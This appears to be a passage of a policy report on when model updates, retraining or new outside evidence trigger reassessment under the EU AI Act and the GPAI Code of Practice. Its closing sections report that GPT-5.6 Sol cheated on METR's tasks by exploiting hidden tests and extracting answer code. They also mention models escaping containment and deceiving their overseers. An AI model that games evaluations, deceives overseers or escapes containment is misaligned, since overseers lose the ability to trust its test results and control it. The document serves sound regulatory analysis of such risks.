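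If the retailer's HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, the kind of data stays the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Since the requirements cover both accuracy and the data behind a system, even a slight shift arguably affects compliance. Whether retraining is a substantial modification then depends on the vendor's assessment. If the vendor planned for annual retraining and set a maximum difference between groups, a result within that limit is foreseen. If the assessment doesn't mention retraining, the retailer may become a provider by retraining the model, even if this looks like maintenance.

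The retailer can also use the vendor's interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews, although the code and training data stay the same. A vendor that supplies such an interface expects customers to use it, but may not have considered every combination of settings. If it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 points, its assessment covers a cut-off of 70 but not one of 30.

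In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's predictive accuracy. A vendor whose tool runs on Model M would face this question when moving to Model M's successor. The successor may well be better overall, but the vendor's evidence about accuracy and bias came from testing the tool with Model M. CERRE's answer again depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap. A sentence stating that the vendor may replace the model would formally anticipate the swap but provide no evidence about a model that did not yet exist. A plan that requires the new model to pass the original tests before the swap would be much stronger.

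The developer of the underlying model might also update it without the vendor's involvement. Article 3(23) doesn't specify who has to make the change, so the vendor's tool could undergo a substantial modification before the vendor notices. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information needed for compliance, and advance notice of model updates would be an obvious item to include.

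### A chain of hospital systems

In CERRE's hospital example, a vendor recalibrates one of four systems, which estimates risk before surgery. The estimate feeds both the ward monitor and a system that suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation. The ward monitor's output in turn helps the hospital allocate beds and decide on discharges. An error can therefore influence several decisions about the same patient.

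An improvement can cause harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old estimator exaggerated the risk for elderly patients and scored one of them at 30%, while the recalibrated version correctly gives 20%. The ward monitor uses tight alarm limits for patients above 25% and looser ones for everyone else, and its vendor tuned those limits on the old scores. After the update, this patient gets the looser limits, so the alarm may sound later than it should even though the estimate is more accurate.

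No one in this chain has a clear duty to repeat a conformity assessment. The estimator's vendor declared its update in advance, and the other three systems have not changed. The combination performs differently, but nobody assessed it as a single system, so it has no baseline of its own.

For such cases, CERRE points to the rules on post-market monitoring and agreements between suppliers. Under Article 72, monitoring must include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems. The ward monitor's vendor might catch the problem this way, but only if it learns that the estimator has changed or sees the effect in data from the hospital.

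### Broad and narrow baselines

The breadth of the initial assessment affects how many reassessments follow and, as CERRE observes, how the work is divided between companies. A vendor that assesses one narrow configuration has less to do before release, but its customers can easily become providers when they adjust the product. If the vendor instead assesses a wide range of uses and settings, it does more of the work itself and leaves customers more freedom to make changes.

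There are good reasons to allow broad baselines. A provider that has tested its tool with many kinds of jobs and settings knows more about the risks than one that has tested a single configuration. Advance planning also lets providers correct faults quickly. CERRE argues that too wide a definition of substantial modification could discourage providers from improving their systems, because each improvement might bring new obligations.

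The main objection is that it is easy to word an assessment so broadly that it covers most future changes. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, writes its own assessment and could try to cover "periodic retraining and replacement of the underlying model" in a single sentence. If the authorities accepted this, the provider could change almost everything about the tool without assessing it again.

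Small updates can also add up. Suppose that each of five updates makes a tool 1 percentage point less accurate for applicants over 50. Each might pass as routine, but together they reduce accuracy by 5 points. The definition helps a little because it refers to the initial conformity assessment rather than the previous version, so an authority could compare the current tool with the original. But it refers to "a change" in the singular. As a possible backstop, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

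According to datalawgy, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

A planned change should probably be exempt from reassessment only if the provider has described it specifically, tested the method for making it, and set measurable limits on the result. US medical device regulators already require something similar.

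### Change control plans for medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Repeated submissions would be a heavy burden for AI software that manufacturers retrain often. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The process has five steps:

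1. The manufacturer lists the modifications it intends to make, in enough detail for the FDA to understand and check each one.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol covers the collection of new data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each modification, and the effect of all of them together.
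4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device.
5. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol and the results pass. Other changes remain subject to the ordinary rule, and changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review.

The EU and US approaches both exempt changes the manufacturer planned. But the FDA examines the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of an EU recruitment tool approves its own plan. The FDA also expects the manufacturer to set pass marks in advance, which Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act does not mention.

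For the recruitment tool, such a plan might allow annual retraining on the same kind of data, provided that overall accuracy does not fall and the gap between demographic groups stays within 2 percentage points. If a retrained version failed to meet these conditions, the vendor would keep using the old one. This would resolve most questions about routine retraining. A plan would help less in the hospital unless it also required tests on connected systems, because the risk estimator could pass every test in its own plan and still disrupt the ward monitor.

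### Software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, has almost the same definition. A change after release is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. For this law, the Commission has at least drafted guidance on software updates.

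According to CERRE's summary, the draft's test is whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new threat vectors (routes by which an attacker could reach the product), new attack scenarios, and changes in the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified. The draft gives worked examples of both substantial and routine updates.

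This approach handles improvements better than the word "affected" does. An update that closes a security hole and introduces no new risk would be routine, even though it changes how well the product meets the requirements. The same reasoning could apply to AI. When a vendor replaces the model in its recruitment tool, the useful questions would be whether the new model can fail in new ways and whether known failures have become more frequent or more harmful.

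But the AI Act protects more than security. An update to a recruitment tool could lower the scores of women returning from a career break without making the tool less secure. CERRE therefore recommends borrowing the cybersecurity guidance's method but not its specific thresholds. It also recommends keeping the two laws' definitions aligned, since some products will fall under both.

### New information about an unchanged system

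None of these tests covers a CV-sorting tool that has ranked applicants with foreign degrees too low since it first went on sale. If an auditor discovers the fault, other articles of the Act apply.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether the system still complies. Article 9 requires a risk management process over the same period, which providers must regularly review and update, taking account of risks revealed by the monitoring data. Together they come close to a continuing duty to reassess, but the provider updates its own risk analysis and does not have to repeat the formal conformity assessment, as it would under Article 43(4).

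Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The auditor's report would probably give the vendor such a reason even if the vendor disputed it. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities as soon as it becomes aware of the risk. This second duty depends on actual awareness, so it may begin later than the first. A serious incident brings separate reporting duties.

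Article 79 also requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system's compliance if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents such a risk. If the system does not comply, the authority must require corrective action within a period it sets, up to 15 working days. Both duties apply even if nobody has modified the system.

New information can still lead indirectly to a new conformity assessment. The vendor will probably have to retrain or redesign the tool to correct the ranking of foreign degrees. If the vendor did not plan for this repair and it affects compliance, it is a substantial modification under the literal definition. A provider might then prefer a minor patch to a thorough repair, or write "corrections of discovered faults" into its initial assessment. The risk-based approach in the cybersecurity guidance would reduce this problem, because a repair that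 only lowered risk would count as routine.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on recruitment tools begin.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 contains the exemption for older high-risk systems, and the preamble of the Digital Omnibus dates a system from when the first unit of its type and model went on the market or into service. If this happened lawfully before the high-risk rules began to apply, the provider can keep supplying units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design brings the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment.

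For example, a vendor that first sells its recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private companies for years, but a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement from the start. The idea of a unit also fits machines better than online software, which a vendor may update weekly on its own servers.

Recital 177 of the original Act describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which suggests that replacing the underlying model could end the exemption. But the comparison is incomplete, because an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case its provider cannot use one to show that it foresaw a change. The recital also refers to changes in design or intended purpose, whereas Article 111 mentions only design.

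While the exemption lasts, the provider's monitoring and correction duties under Articles 9, 20 and 72 do not apply either. If an auditor finds that an exempt tool discriminates, the provider may have to act under equality or data protection law, but not under the high-risk rules. A provider that significantly redesigns the tool to correct the fault loses the exemption. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to avoid significant redesigns, even of systems with known faults.

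### The missing guidelines

The Commission plans to produce guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have been published since.

The closest document so far to guidance on substantial modification is the May 2026 draft on classification. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk and that guidance on compliance obligations will follow. The classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus sets deadlines in 2027 for guidance on monitoring plans and on the overlap with other product laws, but none for guidance on substantial modification.

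CERRE wants the guidelines to combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not normally count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical device software already does using a flowchart. It also proposes that the guidelines cover changes outside the model, such as replacing a safety filter or changing how humans oversee the system. Providers of recruitment tools need this advice before 2 December 2027, because every later change will be measured against the assessments they write for that date.

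## When a safety justification is "materially undermined" under the EU Code of Practice

The provider of a high-risk system can avoid a new conformity assessment by foreseeing a change. The EU Code of Practice, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, instead requires providers that sign it to state in advance what would make their safety case fail, and to reassess the model if any of those things happens.

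The rule is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter applies only to providers that have signed it, and only to their general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as Model M. Signatories use it to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

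### The justification and its stated limits

Before release, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose. The list must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
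3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

For the four risks that are always on the list, the criteria in the third step must include risk tiers. A tier is a measurable level of capability, and at least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin to allow for later gains in capability, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users bypass.

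The signatory then submits a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the signatory decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

In a hypothetical example, Model M's developer uses a set of hacking tasks to measure cyber risk. It places the next risk tier at a score of 50% and keeps a margin of 10 points, so it accepts the risk as long as the score stays below 40%. Model M scores 30%. The developer might then state that its safety justification no longer holds if Model M scores 40% or more with any widely available tool, if someone finds a reliable way around the filter that blocks hacking requests, or if the weights are stolen.

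The Code does not specify how precise the conditions must be. The AI Office could check a condition such as a score of 40% on a named test, while "a material increase in cyber capability" would add nothing to the general rule. Signatories have an incentive to list few conditions and word them vaguely, because each one can later oblige them to reassess. But "reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, so a signatory that leaves out an obvious condition has not complied with Measure 7.2. It also gains little by the omission, because other events can trigger the duty to reassess.

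### Grounds for an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety justification "has been materially undermined". As part of the update, the signatory must repeat the four-step assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate.

A safety justification is "undermined" only by changes that weaken it, so extra training that only makes Model M harder to misuse requires no update. By contrast, even an improvement can count as a substantial modification under the AI Act's definition because it "affects" compliance.

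Samwald and colleagues list five examples of reasonable grounds:

1. One of the stated conditions of failure has come about. In the example, Model M has scored 40% on the hacking tasks.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so. Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, and affordances include the tools and computing power available to it. The Code mentions further training, additional tools and more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to produce its answers.
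3. The use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred that involved the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have cast doubt on the assessment itself, for instance because test methods have improved or because test results turn out to be a poor guide to behaviour in real use.

These examples cover changes to the model and changes in what is known about it. Model M's new tool setup falls under the second example even though its weights have not changed since release. The research paper on Model M's deceptive behaviour would come under the fifth, and the incident with another company's model under the fourth. In the third example, "use" includes use by anyone, so if thousands of customers began to give Model M control of their servers, its developer might have to reassess it even if the developer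 had changed nothing.

A fine-tune by a single customer fits the list less well, since it hardly changes how people use Model M overall. But the Code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. If the customer's 5 × 10^21 FLOP of training removed Model M's refusals, and the justification assumed that they would survive such training, the developer would have grounds to update its report. It would first have to find out about the fine-tune, which is much easier if the customer used the developer's API.

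The Code also makes it harder for a developer to release a compressed version of its model without testing it. Throughout a model's life, signatories must run lighter tests at trigger points that they set in their frameworks. These points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. If a lighter test gives a worrying result, the signatory must assess the model in more depth or repeat the full assessment. However, the Code does not expressly require signatories to set a trigger point for compression.

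### Deadlines

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The signatory deliberately changes the model, undermines the justification by doing so, and releases the change on the market | Full assessment and updated report before the release |
| Any other ground for an update | Within a "reasonable amount of time" after the signatory becomes aware of the ground |
| Six months have passed since the last report on one of the signatory's most capable models | Updated report due, with three exceptions |
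| The signatory has approved an updated report internally | Access for the AI Office within five business days |

If Model M's developer wants to sell the new tool setup itself, and the setup undermines the justification, the developer must finish reassessing the model first. If customers assemble the same setup from other companies' tools, the developer has a reasonable time to finish the reassessment after it finds out. This difference is understandable because the developer controls only its own releases. But in the second case people are already using the more capable combination, so the developer has reason to work quickly.

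The strict deadline also depends on the developer's own judgement. It applies only if the change undermines the justification, so a developer that considers its change immaterial can release it straight away.

The Code does not define a reasonable amount of time, but other provisions give some idea of it. An appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, including the time to design, run and analyse them. A reassessment that needs new tests will therefore usually take a month or more. A signatory would struggle to justify taking longer than six months to reassess one of its most capable models, since it may have to provide an update every six months even when nothing has gone wrong.

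Under the Code, the duty exists once the signatory has reasonable grounds, but the time limit runs from when it "becomes aware" of them. A company that has not read a researcher's warning can therefore argue that the period has not started. This argument would be weaker if the company had neglected the monitoring the Code requires, which includes watching for this kind of information.

Model M can normally stay on sale during the reassessment. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and its earlier determination formally stands until a new one replaces it. If the signatory can reasonably foresee that it will soon have to find the risks unacceptable, it must act before making the new determination, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model if necessary.

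A signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, so slow approval also delays the AI Office's access. To speed up a release, a signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must then immediately provide an interim version that includes the justification.

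### The six-month update

A signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market, even if none of the five grounds has arisen. It does not have to do so if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
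- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The first exception does not contain the word "materially", so on a literal reading it would stop applying if Model M's French grammar improved slightly. The exception also means that the six-month update is not a regular check for new knowledge. If Model M stays the same while testing methods improve, the developer has to reassess the model only if the improvement gives the developer reasonable grounds under the general rule.

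The second exception depends on a planned release, which may be delayed. Suppose Model M's update is due on 1 September, and its developer skips it because the successor is scheduled to go on sale on 20 September. If the successor is then delayed until December, the reason for the exception no longer applies and the developer presumably owes the update, but the Code contains no rule for this.

After the successor's release, Model M may no longer be among its developer's most capable models. The Code doesn't specify how many models belong to that group. Once Model M is outside the group, the developer has to update Model M's report only when one of the other grounds arises, even if Model M still has more users than the successor.

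Industry has objected that six-monthly reporting is not risk-based. The passing of six months is not evidence that a model has become more dangerous, and safety staff writing a routine report have less time to investigate real warning signs.

A fixed date is useful mainly because, unlike a trigger based on events, it does not depend on the company noticing an event and accepting that it matters. A periodic update can also catch changes that build up gradually. If five updates to Model M each raise its score on the hacking tasks by 2 points, the developer might consider each one immaterial, but together they raise the score from 30% to 40%, the level at which the developer's justification no longer holds. The rule is also already partly adjusted for risk, because it covers only a signatory's most capable models and exempts those that have not changed. Signatories can reuse the parts of an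 assessment that are still appropriate, and small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The objection is strongest for models that have changed only trivially. Adding "materially" to the first exception would deal with it, but would again let the provider decide whether a change matters.

### Updates and successors from the same provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, Model M stays the same model however often its developer updates it, but the successor is a separate model. Before releasing the successor, the developer must therefore assess it and submit a Model Report, as it did for Model M. If the developer cannot explain one model's risk assessment without referring to the other, it can cover both in a single report.

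Releasing a successor does not in itself oblige the developer to reassess Model M, but work on the successor may produce new information about Model M. For example, while testing the successor, the developer may find a better way to draw out hacking skills. If the same method works on Model M, its original score of 30% may have been too low.

Updates to Model M itself are versions of one model. Samwald and colleagues accept that a model can have many versions that differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. To prevent a provider from assessing only the safest ones, they generally count all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

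The Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 would have treated some of the original provider's own changes as creating a new model if they used more than one third of the compute threshold for general-purpose models. With the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP, that limit would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Model M's original training compute. A large round of further training with 10^25 FLOP would use about 300 times the limit. Under the final guidelines, Model M remains the same model after such a round, or a much larger one.

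Dropping the draft rule had clear advantages. Developers of the largest models update them often, and the rule's low limit could have turned many routine updates into new models, each with its own paperwork. It would also have given providers a reason to split their training into small portions to stay under it. With a single lifecycle, the AI Office can follow a model through one series of reports, each with a changelog explaining what the signatory changed and why.

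The Commission gave up a trigger that it could check against a number. A large update now requires a reassessment before release only if it materially undermines the justification, and the provider judges this first. The final rules also treat companies differently for the same work. If another company trains Model M further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it passes the one-third limit for downstream modifiers, becomes a provider and must notify the Commission. The original developer could do the same training and have no new model to notify. This is because the original developer already has a provider's duties, while the other company would otherwise have none. But the training could change the model's risks just as much in both cases.

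A compromise would keep the single lifecycle but require a new evaluation after a set amount of additional training compute. The Code comes close to this by naming training compute as a possible trigger for lighter tests, but it lets the signatory set the amount.

An update can also be hard to tell from a successor, for instance if a developer resumes pre-training from Model M's existing weights and sells the result under a new name. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in its summary, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, that the guidelines contain no exhaustive method for deciding when a modification results in a new model.

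### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. The signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for the reduced work on cyber offence but not on manipulation.

A reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the Code was published, or it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. Second, the signatory must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

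The new model then qualifies as similarly safe or safer if:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm
- it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- the signatory knows of no other difference, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would point to a material increase in risk.

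For a model that qualifies, the signatory does not have to use independent outside evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access for monitoring afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-month updates. These concessions make sense for a model such as a smaller, cheaper version of Model M, because repeating every test on it would probably reveal little.

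The reference model is the weak point, because a signatory can use one that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 and that may never have been through the full assessment. Small increases in risk may also accumulate if a similarly safe model can itself become the reference for the next one. The Code does not expressly rule this out, although a model that skipped parts of the full assessment may not meet the condition of having completed it.

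Suppose the developer releases Model S, a smaller version of Model M, and treats it as similarly safe. Outside researchers then show that Model M is much better at hacking than its developer believed, so Model M no longer counts as a safe reference. The developer has six months to find another reference model for Model S or complete all the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The concession exempts Model S only from the periodic update, not from the general duty in Measure 7.6. This matters if the finding about Model M is serious, because Model S may well have the same hidden ability and six months is a long time to wait. If the finding also gives the developer reasonable grounds to doubt its justification for Model S, the developer must update the report for Model S within a reasonable time, which could be much less than six months. The Code does not explain how the two periods interact.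 A sensible reading is that the developer must promptly reassess the risk that the finding concerns and has up to six months to complete the other missing parts.

### What the AI Office told signatories in 2026

The AI Office discusses the Code with signatories in the Signatory Taskforce. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use data on how people use a released model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can complement pre-release tests and inform the assessment of systemic risk.

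Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring. One purpose of this monitoring is to show whether a Model Report needs an update, so it supplies much of the evidence for the duty in Measure 7.6. Signatories can collect feedback from users, pay people who find flaws, watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. If they run products built on their own model, they must also monitor it in those products. A company that sells Model M through its own chatbot can therefore learn far more than one that publishes the weights and no longer sees what users do.

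The taskforce also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax the limits in its safety framework if competitors release potentially unsafe models, on the argument that its own model then adds little to the danger. CADE's two summaries describe the clauses differently. The first refers to a provider advancing its model's capabilities in response to competitors, while *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to a provider changing its safety approach. In both accounts, the AI Office insisted that signatories should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

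The German trade press article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) also claims that a provider relying on such a clause must document which competing model it uses for comparison and which checks it still carries out. Neither of CADE's summaries contains this requirement, so it may be the magazine's own interpretation.

A marginal-risk argument also makes a justification less stable. Suppose Model M's developer accepts a cyber risk because a rival model already gives hackers the same help. If the rival company then withdraws its model or fixes the problem, Model M adds much more to the overall danger, even though nobody has changed Model M. The developer should probably list the rival model's withdrawal or repair among the conditions under which its justification would fail.

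Since August 2026, the AI Office has also asked individual companies about their monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of its first formal requests for information covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The article dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) gives 24 August.

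The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models had escaped containment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), it asked both companies to identify all such incidents and to say whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result. By asking about these changes, the AI Office came close to asking whether the incidents had undermined the companies' earlier justifications. The Commission's notice does not include their answers.

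### Who decides what is material

The provider is the first to decide whether its safety justification has been materially undermined. Measure 8.1 requires it to allocate responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing systemic risk. One way to comply is to assign support and monitoring, including risk assessments, to a senior executive who is not responsible for research or product development. This separation matters for Measure 7.6 because an executive who has promised customers a new feature has a strong reason to consider the change immaterial.

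The Code's glossary doesn't define "materially", but signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out to interpret the Code's measures on responsibility by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, while also considering proportionality. The same methods can help interpret "materially".

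On a narrow reading, something materially undermines the justification only if it shows that the risks are no longer acceptable. But a signatory has to repeat the assessment to find that out, so on this reading it would have to know the result before starting. The wording of the rule on revising safety frameworks also counts against this reading. There, Samwald and colleagues refer to risks "not being acceptable" when they mean that, but they use different words in Measure 7.6. A more plausible reading is that a finding is material if it removes or seriously weakens a reason on which the justification depends.

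The safety margin can be used to test whether a change is material. If new tools raise Model M's score on the hacking tasks from 30% to 34%, the margin is intact and the developer can reasonably treat the change as immaterial. At 43%, the model is still below the next tier but within the 10-point margin the developer promised to keep, so the original justification no longer holds. Many risks have no score this clear, and a vague justification is harder to undermine than a precise one. A provider that explains its reasons in little detail may therefore have to update them less often, unless the AI Office objects to the lack of detail at the start.

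"Reasonable grounds to believe" requires less than proof but probably more than the "reasonable grounds to suspect" that allow the AI Office to investigate certain AI systems. An anonymous post claiming that Model M can build a weapon would hardly be enough, while a detailed report with results the developer's staff can reproduce would be. When the evidence falls between these extremes, a developer can run a quick check before committing to a full reassessment. It should not be able to avoid the duty by extending the check indefinitely or never starting one.

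The AI Office may not learn of a disagreement for some time, because a signatory that sees no grounds for an update writes no updated report. Once it does, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to Mondaq. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines.

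The Code is voluntary, however, so a breach of Measure 7.6 is not in itself an offence. To penalise a signatory, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risks as Article 55 requires. Measure 7.6 also does not allow the AI Office to declare that a justification has been materially undermined. But the AI Office can send its evidence to the signatory, which must take relevant information from the Office into account when identifying risks. The signatory could then no longer claim to be unaware of the evidence. If the evidence gave it reasonable grounds to believe the justification had been materially undermined, the period for completing the update would have begun.

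## Outside research and better elicitation as new information

Much of the evidence that could undermine a provider's safety justification comes from outside the company, and it can appear when nobody has changed the model. Two tests from 2026 show how much a model's measured abilities can change while its weights stay the same.

### One model on two test harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. Testing a model on it requires a harness, software that shows the model each game state, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see.

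ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

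Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, so a fairer comparison holds the effort constant:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

An evaluator with only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra's success depended heavily on reasoning effort, but effort made almost no difference on the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100, so price would not discourage anyone from using the stronger setup.

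OpenAI had already found a similar effect in a released model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used both settings, so customers had the more capable version before the benchmark scores reflected it.

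Puzzle games do not measure a dangerous capability, so neither result would undermine a safety justification by itself. But a developer could make the same mistake in a hacking test. If better settings added only a third of the points that Astra gained at maximum effort, Model M's hacking score would rise from 30% to 42%, above its developer's limit of 40%.

### One set of results, scored three ways

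An estimate can also change without anyone running the model again. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Sol often cheated. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same kind of harness. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

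| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given, since the tasks are unreliable in this range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

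Suppose a developer's safety justification depended on a time horizon below 24 hours. The standard estimate is under that limit, the estimate that excludes the cheating attempts is over it, and both confidence intervals include it, so the data no longer settle whether the model is under the limit. An inconclusive result can weaken a justification that relied on a conclusive one, even if nobody has demonstrated a greater danger. The developer could restore the justification with a better test or, as METR did, with other kinds of evidence.

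According to R&D World, METR had access to Sol before its release, so the developer could take the results into account from the start. If somebody had discovered the cheating a year later in stored test records, the same rescoring would have been new information.

### Four kinds of finding

The paper on Model M's deceptive behaviour reports a result on the same model, so it clearly applies, but it is uncertain how often the behaviour occurs and in what conditions. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues used eight selected questions, so it shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

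Whether this matters depends on the original justification. If Model M's developer accepted the risk because deception was rare, the researchers would need to show that it is common under realistic conditions. If the developer claimed that Model M does not deceive the people overseeing it, one reproducible case in a realistic task would contradict the claim. If the researchers publish their prompts, the developer should be able to replicate the result fairly easily by running them on the model.

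A result on a similar model is less direct evidence about Model M. The settings that helped Sol in July also helped Astra, a later OpenAI model, in September, but the size of the gain differed. Sol gained 25 points on the public games, and Astra gained about 36 at maximum effort on a different set. There is less reason to expect the same effect in another company's model, which may already retain its reasoning in tests. When a finding concerns a rival of Model M, the developer should check whether the two models share the likely cause, such as training data or a type of safety filter, and if so, run the test on Model M. A full reassessment makes sense if Model M shows the same result, or if the developer cannot test for it and the possible harm is severe.

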